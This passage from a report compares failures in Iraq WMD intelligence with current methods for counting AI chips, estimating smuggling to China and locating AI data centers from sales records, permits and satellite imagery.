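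Without the tubes, little evidence remained. Iraq had tried to buy magnets and machine tools, but these also had ordinary uses, and the sources on the magnets thought they were probably for missiles. The estimate claimed that many workers at a planned magnet factory had come from the old centrifuge program, but they had actually worked on calutrons. The Energy Department also relied on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The IAEA later found that these reports came from forged documents. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

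The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. But the Energy Department analyst who had helped negotiate the estimate told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. He denied that anyone had applied pressure, but his remark suggests that the department was reluctant to go beyond disputing the evidence and dispute the main conclusion too.

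On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, gave the public a simpler version, saying on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation, found that her staff had heard about the Energy Department's doubts almost a year earlier. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that a one-page summary given to President George W. Bush in early October mentioned both departments' dissent.

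### How 1991 shaped the judgment

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, later said that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. Before the Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agents, but in 1995 it admitted to producing about 30 times as much.

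Analysts could reasonably conclude from these surprises that finding nothing proved little. But the commission found that some had gone further, treating contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception and requiring proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

Iraq's circumstances had also changed since 1991. Bombing had destroyed most of its main nuclear plants, inspectors had spent years in the country, and many of its scientists had left for better jobs abroad. An analyst who expected another large hidden program had to explain how Iraq could have built one under those conditions.

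The same expectations helped a fabricator, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, although the foreign intelligence service questioning him would not give the Americans direct access. Largely because of his story, the October estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. Pasechnik was also a single insider describing a hidden germ program, but British officers could question him in person, and another defector and laboratory visits later supported his account.

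### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild it. It also found no mobile germ-weapon plants. It concluded that the Nasser 81 rocket best explained the tubes. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them to help make the rockets.

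The group also found an explanation for the tubes' unusual precision. The rockets were inaccurate, and engineers feared the impatient official in charge of military industry. They had no time to find the cause, so they asked for tighter specifications. Oddly, shortly before the war the rocket program was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while its buyers were still seeking the precise ones abroad. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials.

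In March 2005 the presidential commission called the nuclear judgment above all a failure of analysis. Saddam Hussein's intentions were hard to discover, but American agencies could have answered the technical question of whether the tubes fitted a rocket before the war. CIA analysts had by then accepted that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the agency had still not published a correction.

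## Counting AI chips and tracing their buyers

Unlike Iraq's aluminum tubes, whose purpose American agencies disputed, Nvidia H100s have a known use, so an observer of AI chips mainly has to work out where they went. Public records give a fairly good count of how many chips manufacturers have sold and show who bought most of them. But the untraced chips could still train a leading model many times over.

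### Few companies can make them

An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory, and the two must sit close together in one package. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies can supply these parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced logic and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

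Iraqi engineers could build calutrons from ordinary laboratory parts, but no country can build an H100 that way. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

Chip components provide a second way to count chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced logic, packaging and memory the leading chip designers consume. An analyst can compare these estimates with the designers' reported sales, much as Lowenhaupt's section compared Soviet calcium with Soviet ore. If the packaging could have produced far more chips than the designers reported selling, some chips would be missing from the accounts.

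### From sales figures to owners

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and, as a public company, has to publish its revenue. Epoch AI starts its chip counts from these accounts. Nvidia's data center revenue was $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 and $115.3 billion in the following year, including $102.3 billion for computing hardware. Analysts estimate the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by the average price per chip. At an illustrative average of $30,000, the $102.3 billion would buy 3.4 million chips, and at $25,000, 4.1 million. Nvidia's comments to investors about which chip models are selling help narrow the range.

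Nvidia has also told investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide this half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and checks some of the results against the companies' total capital spending. Individual figures can still be far off. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's chips in 2024, but Meta had announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta did not confirm whether it had met the plan.

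AI chips are easier to count when the company that owns them is seeking investors. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. A year later it disclosed only its power, 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the added power into chips and estimated the fleet at about 781,000 H100-equivalents. Using the ratio of computing capacity to power at another large site gave 734,000, 6 percent less. Epoch AI's figure also implied revenue of $4.9 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The estimate is probably good, but it relies on disclosures that a developer with a secret project would not make.

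By Epoch AI's count, the five big customers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### The chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to count the world's advanced AI chips by owner. Of 20.2 million chips, they traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

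They call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably much smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous, and a million H100-equivalents running at the rate assumed earlier for Grok 4 could repeat that model's training run in about two weeks.

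Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI lists dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by non-US governments, and scientific laboratories among the likely owners, but nobody has published a full breakdown. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025.

The remainder is also sensitive to small mistakes in the total, as it was when CIA economists subtracted ordinary industry's use from the Urals power supply. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not been subtracting Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated both the world total and the untraced remainder by about a million H100-equivalents. That was 5 percent of the total, but it equals 30 percent of the 3.36 million.

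Delivery times also make chips harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for a building. That is nearly as many as the 4.5 million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign to a company. Many chips that an observer failed to find in data centers would therefore be awaiting installation, not deliberately hidden. The count also leaves out Nvidia's $21 billion of inventory.

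Even a complete record of who owns AI chips would not rule out a secret program run by a known owner. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The 1.5 million difference is about two and a half times the total that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, was using. Google could therefore give a secret project several hundred thousand H100-equivalents while staying within the estimated range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers and the undeclared use of known ones as separate problems, and ranks satellite images and open-source information among the less robust ways of checking.

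Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. If outsiders keep tracing the same percentage of that computing power, the untraced amount will grow just as quickly.

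### Smuggling as a test of detection

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Since then, smugglers have had to evade manufacturers, customs officers and prosecutors, who all had reason to look for smuggled chips.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, as summarized in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the intermediary bought roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers starting in about 2024, and more than $510 million worth went through it to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.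 Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, puts the total at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The scheme began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious earlier, and as the intermediary's orders grew, they held up shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that the defendants got the holds lifted, produced false leases to suggest that the intermediary had enough data center space, and set out non-working replicas for inspectors. Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared replicas for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. The contractor has pleaded guilty, but Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that the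 co-founder pleaded not guilty.

Replicas can deceive an inspector who counts boxes, but running tens of thousands of AI chips requires buildings and power, and prosecutors say the intermediary had nowhere to put what it was buying. An inspector could have learned more by asking to see the chips running. Epoch AI also notes a long gap between an official hold on shipments to the intermediary and the public charges, so officials may know of other cases that public estimates leave out.

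The Justice Department's December 2025 announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes a smaller case. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the public learned of it only in December, 14 months after the exports began. Prosecutors did not explain in the announcement what had first alerted them, but they traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The Wire China found in the court documents that a customer wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips.

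Those 2,400 chips cost $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, so the dollar value of a case can greatly overstate how many chips arrived.

In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling another $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

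Researchers without the power to subpoena bank records have found much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in about half a year. It also found 50 suspicious shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million, or about 0.5 percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, whereas Hsu's paperwork had misdescribed the goods.

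Comparing totals worked better than searching for individual shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there had less reason to disguise them than exporters in Malaysia did. Two customs services can classify the same goods differently, which might explain part of the gap. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, well after the chips had moved.

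Journalists made a similar subtraction for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the subtraction does not show where they are.

### How many chips got through

Three public estimates of the total rely on such cases and on reporters' interviews with sellers in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave the first estimate. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI then built its own model.

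| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Zakaria | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. If A is the computing power in known cases that really reached China and d is the fraction of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover, the total is

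$$N=\frac{A}{d}$$

Suppose A is 150,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what the public allegations add up to. The total is then about 190,000 if d is 80 percent, 600,000 if d is 25 percent, and 1.5 million if d is 10 percent. Epoch AI used roughly this range of detection rates, with 25 percent as its middle value. It based that value partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

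Epoch AI also estimated the total from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one handled. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods are not fully independent because several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the two estimates also made the final range narrower than either method's range.

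Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is enough chips to match Grok 4's training run, provided that one developer controls all of them. At the rate assumed for Grok 4, that many chips could do it in 50 days, and the number in the central estimate could do it in 22. But the evidence suggests that the chips went to many buyers, often in batches of hundreds or a few thousand, and the totals do not show whether anyone has since gathered them together.

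Counting smuggled chips also raises China's estimated share of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 1.12 million H100-equivalents in China, about 5.5 percent of their total, but that figure covers only official sales and Chinese-made chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling brings the share to nearly 9 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI separately estimated from customs records that China had about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022. The two estimates cover different periods, so they match only approximately.

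### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors had read that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million and feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

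The $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek published the report in late December 2024, about a month before the shares fell. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to comply with the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The run would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek described.

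A reader could check whether this was believable. Training takes about six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses on each token, a short piece of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx 3.3\times10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

That is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip over the reported hours, a third of the H800's maximum in a common 16-bit format. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so the chips could easily have reached that rate. The whole run used less than 1 percent of the computing Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

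But the $5.576 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded staff, chip purchases, and most of the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

Estimates of the company's total chip count were much higher than 2,048. High-Flyer's engineers had described a cluster of 10,000 older A100s in a 2024 paper. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but gave no source. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but as a mixture of roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and many H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, at about 15 percent of an H100's speed, the fleet would equal about 24,500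 H100s, about half of Wang's figure. Either estimate is compatible with training V3 on 2,048 chips, since a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

IFP, a Washington think tank, concludes that DeepSeek trained its models on American chips sold legally before the United States closed the gaps in its export rules, so it would not have needed smuggled chips. IFP adds that the computer used for V3 probably violated a separate restriction on using such chips in large supercomputers. Nvidia's reported sales included legal purchases like these, but outsiders saw only a total for China, not the buyers' names.

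DeepSeek had concealed little about its methods. Its May 2024 paper on V2, an earlier model, explained the main techniques behind V3's low cost. Some specialists remarked on V3's small budget as soon as the December report came out. The surprise in January was mostly among investors, officials and journalists, who had probably not read either paper and noticed the company when its free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Many of them had also assumed that export controls would keep Chinese developers far behind. Like the German physicists who had noticed the missing fission papers, they held a strong belief that made the evidence easy to overlook. They then misleadingly compared the cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets.

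Even an accurate count of DeepSeek's chips would have been a poor warning of its capability, because DeepSeek got more out of each chip than most observers expected. Anyone who assumed it used chips only as efficiently as American labs usually did would have underestimated it. The CIA had the same difficulty with Soviet diffusion plants, because it knew more about how much power they received than about how efficiently they used it to produce enriched uranium.

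### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Developers can use chips without buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips under their owner, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are not included in China's total.

Fortune (2025) describes one example, first reported by the Wall Street Journal. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on local servers with Nvidia chips. They planned to take the finished models home. No chip crossed the Chinese border, so customs records would not have revealed the project.

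*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent. That is eight times China's official holdings, though most of it presumably goes to other customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials cannot know how China is using rented capacity without something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

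Until late 2026, American export controls generally allowed these rentals. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. License applications could give officials a record of large rentals that they previously lacked. The applications will be less useful where an operator does not know who its customer really is, which may be common because the chips can pass through several companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

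A count based on Nvidia's sales also leaves out chips made in China. Epoch AI includes Ascend chips from Huawei, the main Chinese producer, in its China total. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Huawei's output is harder to estimate than Nvidia's because part of it depends on old stocks of parts. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled logic dies and high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect, and that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies, sometimes in violation of American rules. A chip needs both a die and memory, so the scarcer part limits output, and analysts currently expect memory to be scarcer. A similar judgment about Soviet uranium ore misled American analysts in 1947.

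## Finding AI data centers by their buildings and power use

Sales records can show who bought AI chips, but they rarely show which building the chips went into. Large AI data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above because much of their cooling and electrical equipment is outdoors. By December 2026, researchers using satellite images and public documents had located sites with a little under half of the world's AI computing power. They had found few of the sites in China, and nobody has shown that small data centers can be found reliably from space.

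### From a news story to a rooftop

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers usually start looking for data centers with company announcements, news stories, social media posts or commercial databases, which may give only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through pictures of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a group of large buildings there and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

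From above, a data center's main building looks much like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling units on the roof or along the walls, a line of backup generators, and a substation that lowers the voltage of the incoming power. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks instead. Chinese companies often put a roof over the substation, so an analyst has to look for the cables coming out of it.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels about ten meters wide. These are good enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. To count fans, Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

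### Counting the fans

A data center needs enough cooling to remove the heat from its chips, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says the group relies on cooling because it often has little other information about power.

Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit predict fairly well how much heat the unit can remove. The power available to the computing equipment, called IT power, is then

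$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{number of cooling units}\times\text{capacity of each unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate a site's total power, including the power used for cooling, the group normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

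One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4.396 kilowatts of cooling, so the capacity in the permit is

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3}\times 4.396\text{ kilowatts}\approx 211.7\text{ megawatts}$$

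The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. The heat the towers can remove should lie between the building's IT power and its total power. Google's usual ratio of total power to IT power is 1.2, so the computers could draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

The model is less accurate than this example suggests. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. In other cases, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of estimates based on other evidence, such as the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so it may do worse on new ones. The group expects about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140.

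Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat with the same fans. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess, and the cooling model does not cover them, because they have no obvious fans outside even though one building can house tens of thousands of chips.

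### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

Local permits provide a partly independent check. Most American data centers need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Developers used to install enough backup for the whole site, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less. An analyst who added up the generators at one of these would underestimate the site's power use. Applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But plans change, and many local governments do not put their permits online.

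Epoch AI had six sources on power for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Some were direct reports, and others were estimates based on the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The figures for each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Dividing that by 1.4, its usual ratio of total power to IT power, gives 105 megawatts of IT power.

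The number of chips depends on which chips they are. Suppose they are Nvidia B200s, which can draw 1.2 kilowatts each in the systems that Nvidia sells for such sites. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. One building could then hold

$$\frac{105{,}000\text{ kilowatts}}{1.2\text{ kilowatts}\times 1.74}\approx 50{,}000\text{ chips}$$

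At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is roughly 126,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest of the six power figures would give about 119,000 and the highest about 163,000. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site had 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026, nearly the same ratio of computing to power.

Epoch AI often does not know which chips a building contains, so it assumes they are the types the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It also may not know who is using the chips, since cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. It estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80 percent of a site's capacity, because some equipment is always idle or under repair.

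### Ajman and Memphis

Much of what the public knows about AI data centers comes from company announcements, and companies have reasons to overstate their progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with the public record. Its author had helped build Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

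In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate. An image from five months before the announcement showed only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which was too little to tell that a data center was coming.

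On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the site's steel structures were complete. But the foundations were unfinished in an image from 3 April and still unfinished in late May, and what looked like the steel frame neared completion only around August. The federation's analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The company's opening date also slipped. In October 2024 it promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion. In the April release it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, which fit the images much better. An analyst who relied on the earlier date would have credited the Emirates with 100 megawatts of AI capacity more than a year too early.

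Images of Colossus, the data center xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, for about 200,000 chips, conflicted with permits. The city's utility had published a satellite picture marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the planned one, and the Federation of American Scientists' analyst inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts. This agreed with the utility's statement that xAI would receive 300 megawatts in all. The study appeared after that statement, so the match is a check on the method rather than a successful prediction. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment, about 200 to 500 megawatts, also included the true figure.

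But the utility's figures covered only the power it supplied. xAI had also brought in gas turbines to generate electricity on site. According to the federation, the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The photographs that exposed the turbines came from a specially commissioned airplane flight. The federation's analyst argues that satellite images would also have been enough to count them. This matters for a foreign observer because a government can close its airspace to aircraft but cannot stop satellites from passing over.

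### How much of the world's computing has been found

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the share had risen to 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December Epoch AI estimated it at 46 percent.

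The 46 percent estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power would be at sites the group has not listed. Most of this unlisted capacity is probably not hidden, because the researchers look first for the largest sites and mainly include those that opened in 2024 or later. They think many data centers below 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage, could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

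China is the largest known gap. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of open sources and not to a lack of Chinese data centers.

The best-documented Chinese site is one that Huawei built at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its construction began in October 2023 with an official ceremony, so nobody was trying to hide it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's growth building by building:

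| Date of image | What it showed | Estimated total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, and a crane still over Building 4 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with fans turning and cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with fans turning | 81,000 |

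Analysts can see that a fan is turning because many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, which leaves colored streaks on anything that moves. A turning fan shows that the building is in use, but analysts can only narrow the start date to the period between two images. Building 4, for example, could have started operating at any time in the 68 days between the March and May images.

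Spinning fans also do not show how many of a building's racks are occupied. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent are occupied at Horinger, a figure it took from reports about the surrounding district. If every rack were occupied, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

The type of chip makes an even larger difference. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of IT power, while Meta's site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, has 133 megawatts. Analysts judged from moving fans and parked cars that two of the Utah site's buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates the site's computing power at 151,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice that of Horinger, because Horinger's Huawei chips do much less computing for the same electricity. An observer who assumed that Horinger used American chips would overestimate its computing power by a factor of more than two.

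In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Although these estimates are good evidence about Horinger, they are a weaker guide to China as a whole. A larger site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible owner and user of the chips.

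Together the two sites hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what China officially had at the end of 2025, and China has added more chips since. Outsiders have therefore seen only the buildings that house a small part of China's AI computing power.

In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that such thermal images could help show whether a data center is running by revealing warm roofs and waste heat from cooling units.

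### How small a site can be

All of these sites are large, and analysts usually knew roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Without a tip, the chance of finding a data center depends mostly on its size.

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes at smaller sizes, using the simpler figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The counts of data centers in this table come from a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, except the range for 1 megawatt, which Koopmanschap and Barten derived from it:

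| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centers worldwide above this power | Detection by satellite, if nobody is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | no estimate | reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 | difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | not feasible |

Smaller AI data centers are harder to identify mainly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 needs equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits into a shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning.

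The limit of about 10 megawatts also has some experimental support. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in his small sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that detects half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The classifier also missed no sites in the sample between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range or depend on something other than power. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

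A classifier that reliably identifies known data centers could still produce too many false positives in a national search, because ordinary buildings are so much more common. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 5,900 false positives, several times the estimated number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Analysts would need other evidence, such as power lines or permits, to check the flagged buildings.

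These figures also apply only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They add that it is very uncertain how much concealment could achieve.

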